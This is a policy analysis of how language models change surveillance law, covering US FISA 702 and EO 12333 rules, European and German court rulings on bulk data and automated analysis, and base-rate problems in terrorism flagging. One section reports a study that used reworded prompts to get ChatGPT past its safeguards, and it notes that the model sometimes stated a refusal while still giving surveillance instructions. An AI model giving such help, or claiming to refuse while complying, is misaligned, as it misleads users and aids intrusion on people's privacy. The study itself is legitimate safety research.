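The public has not seen the court's latest opinion on the programme. The Justice Department gave Congress the classified opinion, dated 17 March 2026, and *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Wyden's office, quotes a request by senior senators to publish it within 15 days. The law allows 180 days for a declassification review. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that this deadline passed in September without a release. The opinion was still unpublished in early December.

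### Bulk collection abroad under Executive Order 12333

Collection under Section 702 starts with a target, but Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, also lets agencies collect data abroad without one "when necessary due to technical or operational considerations". They have collected all the calls into and out of a country, or all the data passing through a foreign data centre. In the Bahamas, under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call and kept the recordings for 30 days.

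No court approves this collection. The executive branch writes the rules and supervises itself, and Congress does not have to renew the power. Patel thinks the order almost certainly brings in far more data than Section 702, but no official figures exist to test that. President Biden issued a further order in 2022. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* says this order still stands. The 2022 order tells agencies to prefer targeted collection and limits the use of bulk signals intelligence to a short list of purposes, including counterterrorism. The agencies decide for themselves whether targeted collection would be enough.

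Suppose an agency records every call in a small country, about 50,000 hours a day. At the prices assumed earlier for reading transcripts, analysts would cost about $850,000 a day and a language model about $600, plus transcription. The agency could summarise every call before deleting the recordings, so a 30-day limit on keeping recordings would protect callers much less than it once did, unless the rules also required the agency to delete the summaries.

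### Bulk interception in Europe

European judges have examined bulk interception much more closely. In *Big Brother Watch v UK* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on challenges that campaigners and journalists had brought after Edward Snowden's leaks. The court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, and it did not require reasonable suspicion of anyone in particular. It divided the process into four stages and held that the interference with privacy grows as the process advances:

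1. The agency intercepts communications and the data about them, such as who called whom, and stores them for a time.
2. Software applies selectors to the stored material, and the agency discards much of the rest.
3. Analysts examine what the selectors have picked out.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and may share them with others.

The court required what it called end-to-end safeguards. At each stage the state must assess whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, and the application must identify the types of selector the agency will use. Before analysts use a selector linked to an identifiable person, such as the van-hirer's number, someone inside the agency must approve it and record why it is needed. Independent bodies must supervise the operation and be able to review it afterwards.

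National law must also state the grounds for bulk interception and the circumstances in which an agency may intercept someone's communications. It must set out procedures for authorising the interception and for selecting, examining and using the material, as well as precautions for sharing it. It must limit how long agencies may intercept communications and store the material.

The court found three faults in the UK's old regime: a minister had authorised the interception without independent approval, the applications had not described the categories of selector, and selectors linked to individuals had not needed prior internal approval. By the time of the ruling, Parliament had replaced the regime with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Under that Act, a minister issues a bulk interception warrant if it is necessary and proportionate for stated purposes, and a judicial commissioner must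 approve it. One of the court's judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the ruling too permissive and warned that it had opened the way to mass surveillance in Europe.

These safeguards do not fit AI well. The court assumed that selectors would narrow the material before anyone examined it. A language model can read every stored message for meaning, which combines the second and third stages. An agency might treat its question to the model as the selector and describe that type of question in its warrant application. But a question such as "Who seems angry enough to commit violence?" applies to everyone whose messages the agency holds. It would not trigger the extra approval because it names no individual. A useful rule would have to limit the questions as well as the identifiers.

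### Lighter British rules for some datasets

British law has separate rules for bulk personal datasets, which are collections of information about many people, such as passenger lists and telephone directories. Most of the people in them will never interest the agencies. Under the 2016 Act, an agency needed a warrant from a minister, again with a judicial commissioner's approval, to keep and examine such a dataset. This applied even to material anyone could read, such as news articles.

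The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created the lighter regime that Anderson's review had endorsed for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. To decide whether a dataset qualifies, the agency must consider the nature of the data and how far the people described made the data public or agreed to their publication. It must also consider whether the publisher exercised editorial control, how widely known the data are and whether others have already used them.

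The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, authorises the dataset without involving a minister, and a judicial commissioner normally has to approve that decision. But a commissioner can approve a whole category of datasets for a year, and the agency can then authorise any dataset it judges to fit the category without asking the commissioner again.

The need to train AI models was one argument for changing the law. A review of the 2016 Act observed that the best training data tend to be public and are sometimes commercially curated, and that agencies building models use the structure of a whole dataset instead of looking for individuals in it. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, quotes the passage. Training a translation model on someone's public posts probably intrudes little on their privacy. But the regime also allows agencies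 to examine the data, which can intrude much more. Photographs on open social media accounts are a borderline case if an agency uses them for face matching.

### Buying location and advertising data

Much of the data for sale comes from advertising. When someone opens a free weather app, the app may auction its advertising space. The request for bids can include the phone's advertising identifier, its location and guesses about the owner's interests. Every bidder receives this information, including those that lose. Other data comes from code that app developers get from outside companies and include in their apps. This code can send a phone's location back to the company that wrote it. Data brokers combine these records and sell them.

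Location records may not include names, but a phone that is at one address most nights usually belongs to someone who lives there. Journalists at the German outlets Netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk showed how easily a buyer could acquire 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people, including intelligence staff.

An agency can buy a dataset or pay for a tool that searches the seller's copy. Interface describes one such tool, Webloc, whose data cover hundreds of millions of people. An agency could also set up a front company, join the advertising auctions and collect the data itself.

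In the United States, military and intelligence agencies buy large datasets under Executive Order 12333, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense*. They don't need court approval and generally have to satisfy only their own rules on why they need the data. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that the government maintains these purchases are legal, while civil liberties groups say they violate the Fourth Amendment.

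The legal argument depends on the difference between demanding records and buying them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, extended this to a few hours of location data from Google, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their phone's location. But Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the court as saying that police intruded when they "demand[ed]" the information. An agency that buys data does not demand it, and the seller can refuse.

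*Chatrie* still makes the government's position harder to defend. If people have a privacy interest in the records themselves, paying a broker does not obviously remove it, since the broker has no authority to give up someone else's rights. Congress could settle the matter by statute. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but it did not become law.

AI makes large data purchases more useful because it makes the data cheaper to analyse. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that access to commercial LLMs gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans. This concern has some support in a *New York Times* story, quoted in EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, which reported that the Pentagon wanted the AI company Anthropic to permit the analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their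 locations and web browsing.

European rules also have gaps. Interface surveyed intelligence oversight practitioners from eleven democracies. All but one delegation said nobody informs them when an agency signs a new data contract, and none had binding power to delay or block one. Most could not report publicly on the scale of agencies' access. None had inspected or audited transfers of commercially sourced data to other agencies, though most had the authority to inspect data sharing.

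Evidence of actual purchases varies by country. At least three Hungarian intelligence services have used Webloc since 2022. Norway's oversight committee found that its foreign intelligence service was unlawfully buying metadata without a clear legal basis, and the defence ministry responded by applying the rules for openly available information. Dutch services acquired several datasets, most with tens of millions of records, many of which came from companies' internal systems. France's foreign intelligence service asked in 2021 for a law that would let it buy browsing data, but parliament has not passed one. Interface suspects that the service found another way to get the data, though the request alone does not prove this.

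British law depends less on how an agency got a dataset. MI5 needs a bulk personal dataset warrant to keep location records it has bought, unless the lighter regime applies, which it should not for records of people's movements. The 2024 Act also requires a warrant to examine some datasets that stay on another organisation's computers, unless the same type and extent of access is generally available, including commercially. An agency that subscribes to a search tool on the open market may therefore avoid the warrant it would need if it copied the data.

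This exception reflects the agencies' main defence of buying data, which is that anyone can buy it. In a letter to Wyden in December 2023, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, Ronald Moultrie, argued that no law required a court order for data that foreign adversaries, companies and private individuals could buy just as easily. If the FBI needed a warrant for location records that a hostile intelligence service could order online, it would have less access to them than that service.

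The argument is right about access, but a marketing company cannot arrest anyone or combine the records with intercepted messages. Most people in the data also do not know it is for sale, so its availability is weak evidence that they have accepted the government having it. Interface wants agencies to need a warrant, and wants purchases to be regulated before they sign a contract. That would protect people from their own government but leave the data on sale to everyone else. Restricting sales would also address purchases by hostile states, but the agencies would lose a source they now use.

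## Rules for searching and analysing data already held

An agency has to justify collecting data only once, but can then search it for years. In the United States, minimisation rules set how long an agency can keep Americans' information, who can see it and whether reports can name them. The surveillance court approves the rules for Section 702 data but not those for data collected under Executive Order 12333. Patel argued in July 2026 that agencies could keep minimisation rules in place while using LLMs in ways that leave Americans with little of the protection the rules provide.

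### Deletion after five years

Agencies generally have to delete information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it meets an authorised foreign intelligence need. When humans do the analysis, the limit works largely because they can't read everything in time. If an agency holds a million messages that are almost five years old and its analysts have read 20,000, it deletes nearly all the rest because nobody has found a reason to keep them.

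A model could read all one million items and draft a plausible reason for keeping 300,000 of them. An official would still have to sign for each one, but at a minute each that would take 5,000 hours, so in practice the official would sign in batches. Patel also expects analysts to mark more material as potentially valuable, in case a model finds a connection a person would miss. The five-year limit would remain, but less data would be deleted under it.

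The same model could instead pick out Americans' irrelevant messages for early deletion. Managers would choose between these uses, and the five-year rule permits both.

### Masked names

When an intelligence report mentions an American, the agency that wrote it usually replaces the name with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name must ask that agency, which decides whether the reader needs to know it and records the request and the decision.

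A label such as "USP1" hides a person's name but leaves the surrounding facts in the report. Suppose a report says that USP1 owns a firm in Toledo that exports refrigeration parts, and spoke at a trade fair in Vienna in May. An analyst could probably identify the person from the fair's programme, but it might take an hour, and most analysts would have no reason to try. A model with access to the web, or to enough other reports, could do it in seconds. It might even identify the person without being asked, while answering a broader question about the firm's customers.

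Nobody has requested an unmasking, so there is no request to log. Patel points out that the model's inference can still affect which databases an agency searches next and what ends up in an FBI investigation or an immigration case. If the model infers the wrong exporter, an inspector who later asks why the FBI took an interest in that company may find no record of where the name came from.

### Queries that name nobody

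An FBI employee who wants to search Section 702 data with a term that is reasonably likely to identify a specific American, such as a name or an email address, must write down the reason and normally get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The system records each term so that auditors can check it.

Suppose an FBI analyst wants to know whether a foreign government is behind a protest outside a consulate in Chicago. The analyst asks an LLM connected to the database, "Who is organising Saturday's protest?" Software has already converted every stored message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and retrieves the messages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

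One of the messages is from Ruth Keller, an American who has been writing to a journalist abroad whom the NSA targets. She wrote that the permit had come through, that forty people were coming so far and that she would bring the megaphone. She never used the word "protest", but the model connects her message with the question and responds that she appears to be the organiser.

The log contains, at most, the analyst's question. Because nobody typed Keller's name, nobody had to justify or approve a search for her. The FBI's published count of searches for Americans would not include the question either.

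An official could reasonably argue that "the organiser of Saturday's protest" is itself a term that identifies a specific person, but the analyst did not know beforehand whether the organiser was American. Keyword searches by topic had the same gap long before LLMs. It mattered less then, because a search for "protest" would have missed Keller's message and returned many others for someone to read.

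A model can also write its own search terms, or use an agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, to run them. The FBI has no specific rules on searching data collected under Executive Order 12333 for information about Americans. It needs only a "valid purpose" and general compliance with the law.

### Relying on the model to refuse

AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, so a model might refuse a search that the rules failed to stop. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, published in October, Hussain (2026) tested how far the public version of ChatGPT would help with surveillance. Hussain put 110 requests to versions available between March and May. The requests covered seven categories, including planning surveillance systems, profiling individuals and writing code. Half were in plain language, and half used wording meant to get round the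 model's safeguards.

ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 specially worded ones. Sometimes it stated a refusal but still gave detailed instructions. Hussain refined the requests by testing them on ChatGPT, so these figures do not show how often it complies in general. The two sets of requests also covered different scenarios, so the difference between their results does not measure how much the special wording helped. Some of the requests could have come from an engineer doing ordinary work.

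The study gives agencies little reason to rely on models to refuse, though it did not involve intelligence databases and OpenAI has released newer models since. The question about Saturday's protest is also much milder than a request to build a surveillance system, and a model has no obvious reason to refuse it.

### Germany's 2023 ruling on police data analysis

German courts have paid more attention to what the software does with the data. Police in the state of Hesse bought the Gotham platform from Palantir, a US data analysis company, in 2017. It combined three police databases with other material, including phone records and the contents of seized phones. At the end of 2022, it was open to 2,099 people, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hesse argued that police missed valuable clues when the databases were separate, and that problems with the flow of information had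 become especially clear during a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) is a judgment on Hesse's and Hamburg's laws on police data-analysis software. The court held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police analyse this way. This interference can be more serious than that caused by the original collection, so it needs its own justification.

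Under German law's existing principle of purpose limitation, an authority may reuse data for the task it collected them for. If it wants to use them for something else, the new purpose must be important enough to justify collecting the data again by similarly intrusive means. The court observed that this principle dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing, and what they found out was limited by how much they could review. Software removes that limit and can build profiles of people's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search could produce.

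How much justification the police need depends on the data, the method and the threat. Analysis is more intrusive if it covers bystanders as well as suspects, or if the platform is connected to the internet. It is less intrusive if the law excludes biometric data or makes officers add each file by hand.

Checking a name against stored records is a fairly mild intrusion. An open search is more serious because it looks for statistical anomalies without starting from a known fact or person. Software that rates how dangerous someone is intrudes even more. The court allowed police to use self-learning systems only with special safeguards, because officers may be unable to check how such a system reached its result.

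The threat must then be serious enough for the analysis. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), a summary of the judgment, sets out roughly this scale:

| What the law lets the software do | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles or run open searches across large amounts of data | An identifiable danger to life, liberty or something of similar weight |
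| Carry out more limited analysis that intrudes less | An identifiable danger of fairly serious crime, or a lower threshold if the interests at stake are especially weighty |
| Find only what officers could realistically have found more slowly by hand, or identify dangerous places without producing information about people | Possibly no more than compliance with purpose limitation |

An "identifiable danger" exists when facts already indicate a particular kind of harm in the foreseeable future. An attack need not be imminent, but a general wish to prevent crime is not enough.

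Both states had set almost no limits on the data and methods that could be used, and had not required such a danger. The court struck down Hamburg's power to analyse data as a precaution against future crime. It let Hesse keep its version under tight conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest. That power accounted for about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases a year. A separate power to analyse data to avert a danger remained in force because the complaints about it were inadmissible.

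The technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist, but the court said this made no difference because it had to judge the laws by what they permitted. A German legislature therefore cannot defend a broad power by pointing to the limits of current software.

By these standards, the question about Saturday's protest is an open search. It names no suspect, and a peaceful demonstration endangers no one's life, so German police almost certainly could not run it on a platform holding everyone's case files. The German rule is harder to get round than the American one because it depends on what the software does, rather than on what an analyst types, which an LLM can make irrelevant.

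The judgment also gives some support to the view that automated filtering can protect privacy. The court accepted that a search of many people's data intrudes less if the matching takes seconds and the police do nothing further about people who do not match. For example, an analyst might have to open 400 private messages to find the three that matter. If a model retrieves those three directly, nobody reads the other 397, which better protects the privacy of the people who wrote them.

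The gain disappears if the agency keeps the model's summaries of those 397 messages. It can also disappear if searching becomes so easy that analysts run far more searches. Two hundred searches that each return three messages expose 600 messages to human readers, compared with 400 for the single manual search.

### German law since the ruling

The ruling led to a wave of federal and state laws on police data analysis, according to Bäuerle (2026) in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. He writes that the court had demanded improvements without rejecting the tool altogether, as it had in nearly three dozen earlier cases on security agencies' use of information. Two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised a new legal basis, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). In July 2025 the civil liberties group GFF (2025)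 brought a complaint against the Bavarian rule.

The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Police and the BKA, the federal criminal police. Its main bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), went to parliament in May. It would let the BKA merge and analyse police data when facts support a suspicion that someone has committed a grave crime from a statutory list. The BKA could also do so when facts suggest that a person will commit such a crime within a foreseeable time, and that it will threaten the state, people's lives or liberty, or important property. This second threshold is close to the court's idea of an identifiable danger.

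The bill bars direct connections to the internet, requires special training for staff and forbids basing decisions that seriously harm someone on automated analysis alone. But the BKA's president, a deputy or a legally qualified employee could approve an analysis without a court order. The bill normally requires a court order before the BKA sends data outside the EU for biometric matching, so its drafters considered judicial approval workable for some measures.

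Critics think legislators have learned too little from the judgment. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, say the court explained in detail how to make analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which data to include, and that lawmakers have barely used the advice. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects to the low thresholds and lack of a judge in a related bill on criminal procedure, and warns that the software increasingly influences which patterns the police treat as suspicious. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that the federal bills leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal redress unanswered. The ban on purely automated decisions partly addresses human control, but an officer could probably satisfy it by glancing at a result before opening an investigation.

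Botta (2026, *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*) goes further and argues that merging the databases is a serious intrusion even before anyone runs an analysis. The merged pool contains data on victims, witnesses and bystanders, and the laws set no time limits for storing it there. Hesse told the Constitutional Court that its platform synchronised regularly with the source databases, so data deleted from them was also deleted from the platform. A legal requirement to do this would meet part of Botta's objection.

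GFF (2026) complained in April that the government's drafts would let the police send data to private companies to train AI, with no rules to prevent errors, leaks or misuse. The bill that reached parliament in May requires protection against unauthorised access but leaves the BKA to decide what that protection should be. It also excludes data collected through the most intrusive surveillance.

In October, the Bundestag news item *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the federal powers as planned. Intelligence services work under separate laws, and the Bundestag passed a broad reform of those laws on 13 November after a contentious debate (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*).

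### Tracing an answer to its sources

Two US directives, ICD 203 and ICD 206, set standards for finished intelligence reports, which can be wrong even when the search behind them was lawful. Analysts must document where each claim comes from, describe how credible the source is and separate what they know from what they infer. ICD 206 also requires enough detail for a reader to find and check the sources.

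Patel finds it hard to see how an LLM could meet these standards. When a model answers from its training, it generates text from statistical patterns in a huge amount of writing, so nobody can reliably trace a sentence to a particular document. It may also give a materially different answer if someone repeats the question, which an analyst who asks only once would not discover.

One remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model uses and cites them in its answer. The search that found Ruth Keller's message already works roughly this way. If the answer cited her message, the analyst could open it and see that she had mentioned a permit and a megaphone without saying what they were for. Patel considers the method unproven for intelligence work and notes that the government has not disclosed whether it uses it.

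A citation can lead to a real document that does not support the claim. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford University found this problem in about a quarter of the citations from four AI search engines. Current systems probably do better, but a reader still has to open the document to notice the problem.

An accurate citation can also accompany a false conclusion. In the example of the hired van, Daniel Marsh's airline booking does contain the phone number. A model could write that Marsh is the user of the number, cite the booking and pass a check of its citations. An analyst following ICD 203 would write that the number appeared on Marsh's booking two years ago, and would label the claim that he still uses it as an inference. A reader of that version is much more likely to ask whether Marsh has changed his number.

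The model also cannot cite anything the search missed. If Keller later handed the job to someone else, that message might not be among the closest matches, and the answer would look just as well sourced without it. Agencies should still require citations, because an answer without them is nearly impossible to check. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, makes people less likely to check answers properly.

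### Repairing the rules

Congress could close the gap in the query rules by treating a model's inference about a person as a query for that person. If an answer would name an American not named in the question, the system would show "USP1" instead. The analyst would have to give a reason and get approval before seeing the name. Keller would have the same protection as if the analyst had typed her name, and the FBI would have to count the search.

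This would be awkward to run. The system would need to know that Keller is American, and agencies often do not know the nationality of people in their data. It would also have to catch descriptions, since "the woman who runs the bakery opposite the consulate" could identify her as well as her name. If every broad question produced 30 hidden names, supervisors might start approving them in bulk. An agency could reduce this risk by making analysts ask for one name at a time.

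Logging prompts and outputs is easier. The German bill would require the BKA to log each access, each processing step and the target person, but an open question has no target until the model answers it. A useful log for an LLM would therefore include the question, the answer, the documents the model retrieved, any searches it ran by itself and the model version. The model may answer differently next time, so the saved answer is the only reliable record of what the analyst saw.

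An auditor could search such a log for answers that name an American when the question did not, and would quickly find the Keller search. The log would also be a new database full of guesses about people, so it would need its own access limits and deletion date. Someone would have to review it, and a thousand analysts each asking 30 questions would add 30,000 entries a day.

Besides proof that the old rules still work, Patel wants Congress to make agencies disclose how they train their models, how the models perform and how they affect Americans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a more general demand at a congressional hearing in June, where its witness said governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong and clear safeguards (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI*).

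Proof of this kind is feasible. Testing whether a model can unmask someone is easier than testing whether it can predict attacks, because testers can know the hidden name, but nobody knows what a person flagged by the model would otherwise have done. Testers could give the model 500 old reports whose hidden names they already have, count how many names it recovers, and compare that with how many human analysts recover in an hour per report. They could also add fictional Americans to a copy of the database, ask questions that name none of them, and compare the names in the answers with the entries in the query log. For retention, they could compare the share of Americans' messages kept for more than five years before and after the agency started using the model.

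Someone would have to set the pass mark. A model that recovered 5 per cent of the hidden names might be no worse than a good analyst, but a rate of 60 per cent would mean that masking no longer worked. Agencies would also need to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model or connected it to more data. A model that cannot identify USP1 from intelligence reports alone might be able to do so once it can also search purchased location records.

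## Flagging people as terrorism suspects

The searches described so far start with an officer who has a question. An agency can also use software to search everyone's records for the people who most resemble terrorists. Terrorists are so rare that even a very accurate system will be wrong about most of the people it picks.

### False alarms when plotters are rare

Suppose 600 people in a country of 60 million are plotting attacks, and a system flags 99 per cent of them but only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 594 plotters and about 60,000 other people, so only about 1 per cent of the people it flags would be plotters.

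If an analyst needs two hours to check each name, checking the whole list would take about 121,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 70 analysts. Those analysts would reach a given plotter after six months on average.

A flag is still strong evidence. The system is 990 times as likely to flag a plotter as an innocent person (99 divided by 0.1), so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by 990. But those odds start at about 1 in 100,000, so the flag raises them to only about 1 in 100. For half the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 100,000, and a threshold high enough to achieve that would miss more plotters.

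The result changes if the agency uses the same system only on people it already suspects. Suppose it has 3,000 suspects, of whom 300 are plotters:

| | Whole population | Suspects only | Suspects only, with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 60,000,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Plotters among them | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Innocent people wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Correct flags | 594 | 297 | 297 |
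| False flags | about 60,000 | about 3 | 270 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1% | 99% | 52% |

The last column is more realistic. People usually come under suspicion for reasons such as knowing extremists or having travelled to a war zone, and the software screens for the same things. It will therefore wrongly flag innocent suspects more often than members of the general public. Even so, one analyst could check all 567 names in about eight months. But the system never screens the other 300 plotters, whom nobody suspects yet.

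### Why the true accuracy stays unknown

No agency could establish the 99 per cent figure in this example. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate, because an agency could run the software on 100,000 people chosen at random, almost all of whom would be innocent, and see what share it flagged.

To measure how many plotters the software catches, the agency has to test it on known plotters, and there are few of them. If the software caught 99 out of 100 past plotters, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 95 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Those 100 also came to the attention of the police, often because they made mistakes, and more careful plotters may look quite different in the data.

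Using the system in real investigations doesn't solve the problem of measuring its accuracy, because most of the attacks it predicts never happen. Suppose it flags a man who has bought chemicals, MI5 interviews him, and he does nothing further. He may have wanted the chemicals for his garden, or he may have abandoned a bomb plot because of the interview. The agency would record the same outcome either way. It could count how often analysts agree with the flags, but the software may rely on the same mistaken assumptions about terrorists as the analysts do.

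### Screening air passengers in the EU

The EU's passenger-data system is one of the few large screening systems with published figures. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send passenger name records (PNR), the details people give when they book, to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. The records include names, itineraries and payment details, and airlines send them 24 to 48 hours before a flight leaves.

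The unit's software compares the records with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for, and with preset criteria meant to find people the police do not know about. Staff must review each match before they pass it to the police or another authority. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), part of a review of the directive, gives examples of criteria, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, or luggage that does not suit the length of the stay.

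In 2018 the software flagged 0.25 per cent of passengers, and staff passed on 0.04 per cent of all passengers. In 2019 the figures were 0.59 and 0.11 per cent. Staff discarded about 84 per cent of flags in 2018 and 81 per cent in 2019. The 2019 rates amount to 5,900 flags per million passengers, of which staff discarded about 4,800.

These results look much better than the 1 per cent in the worked example, but the task is easier. The units also look for people wanted for other serious crimes, and to check a match with a wanted list, staff mostly need to confirm the passenger's identity. A date of birth is often enough, but many bookings don't include one. One member state told the European Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because staff could not confirm who the passenger was, so some of the discarded matches may have been correct. The matches that staff passed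 on showed only that someone deserved a closer look.

Germany has had the same difficulty. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports 78,179 "technical hits" in 2020 and attributes many errors to similar names and missing birth dates. In 2024 the police checked 548 million records and made 1,525 arrests, or one for every 359,000 records, which heise's *Surveillance of travel routes* presents as a reason to doubt the system. But heise's *BKA* also lists 3,908 cases of targeted open surveillance, 2,363 of police observation or covert surveillance and 397 refusals of entry. All of these followed from existing notices about wanted people. They show that the system can find people the police are already looking for, but they are almost no evidence that preset criteria can find an unknown terrorist.

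### The 2022 ruling on passenger data

A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's passenger-data law, and the country's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the CJEU upheld the underlying EU directive but interpreted it much more narrowly than many governments had.

The court said that "at least five out of six" matches in 2018 and 2019 were incorrect, a slightly higher share than the Commission's 2019 percentages imply. It accepted that a system with so many false alarms could still help to fight terrorism, because the system had already identified dangerous passengers. But the court held that the system's suitability essentially depended on staff checking the results properly.

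A second check can greatly increase the share of flags that are right. If analysts reviewing the 60,600 flags in the worked example cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people and kept 90 per cent of the plotters, about 600 innocent people and 535 plotters would remain flagged. Nearly half the remaining flags would then be right, but the analysts would have wrongly cleared 59 plotters.

People must set the criteria in advance and aim them at passengers whom the authorities might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime connected with air travel. The criteria must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts against. A last-minute cash booking might count against someone, for example, but a relative's funeral could explain it. The units must review the criteria regularly, partly to reduce false alarms.

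Criteria may not be based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or political opinion. Even a neutrally worded criterion is not allowed if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The court also limited the units to databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. A unit therefore cannot check every passenger against an intelligence agency's wider records.

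Staff must review each match individually, using clear and objective standards, and keep records. They may pass on a name only if the review gives them grounds for reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's result. They may not base a decision that significantly affects someone on an automated match alone. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, though officials need not show them the criteria at that stage.

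The court also barred self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It reasoned that people might be unable to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the individual review pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy.

This leaves some uncertainty about other forms of machine learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, interprets the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria. If engineers train a model on old bookings and fix its weights before a unit uses it, the model cannot change its own criteria, so it seems to fall outside the literal ban. But if the model produces only a score, such as 0.93, a reviewer has no explanation to check, and the court's objection to opacity still applies. A unit would face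 less legal risk if it used machine learning to suggest rules and had staff write, test and approve them.

### How states have complied

The ruling also limited which flights the units may cover and how long they may keep the data. States may screen all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time. Otherwise they must choose particular routes or airports and justify the choice. They may keep all passengers' data for six months, but after that only the data of passengers whom objective evidence links to terrorism or serious crime. The directive had allowed them to keep everyone's data for five years.

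Governments were reluctant to accept this. In September 2022, several told their counterparts that screening only some flights within the EU had "significant disadvantages", according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that two months later, members of the European Parliament were worried about attempts to circumvent the judgment.

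Nearly three years after the ruling, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) found that some states had started to adapt but that there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". The board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, told states to amend their laws as well as their practice. It recommended that they normally reassess their choice of flights within the EU at least every six months. It also advised that an officer inside the police could not give the independent approval the court requires before investigators access stored records.

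Germany stores air passenger data for only selected routes within the EU, according to the opposition MPs whose questions appear in the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). This complies with the ruling only if a documented threat justifies the choice of each route.

Many governments want to screen more travellers. According to heise, a Council document leaked to the civil liberties group Statewatch sets out plans to extend the system to ships, long-distance buses and international trains. It also suggests using the data for border management and migration control, although the court held that the directive's list of purposes is exhaustive. Governments would need new legislation, which would have to respect the same fundamental rights.

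### The case for regulated prediction

*Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that using AI to flag terrorism suspects is not inherently wrong. States already make predictions when they try to prevent attacks. AI can supplement investigations of known suspects by searching across much of a population for patterns that a person could not see. This may help a state protect its citizens' lives.

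The paper accepts that analysing some kinds of public data in bulk intrudes on privacy, but argues that this can be justified within a strong legal framework. It proposes giving agencies broader access to less intrusive data, directly regulating how they and private companies use it, and limiting what the state can do to people based on the results. Well-regulated prediction might be more transparent, more proportionate and less discriminatory than current practice, since existing rules can make the tools less useful without adequately protecting rights.

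Leaving dates of birth out of the passenger system, for example, protects passengers' privacy slightly but exposes people with common names to mistaken matches. A 2025 EU regulation provides for airlines to send passport details to the units for law enforcement, which should reduce these errors. It will also mean processing more data about everyone, at greater cost, as a 2026 Bundestag paper notes.

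Limits on what the state can do in response to a flag matter most, because most of the people flagged may be innocent. A 1 per cent chance that someone is plotting an attack is a thousand times the average. That could justify an analyst spending two hours on records the agency lawfully holds, but not an arrest, because 99 out of 100 people arrested on that basis would be innocent. If the analyst finds that the person has been asking how to make detonators, the probability rises and the agency may reasonably do more.

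### Bias, secrecy and weak evidence

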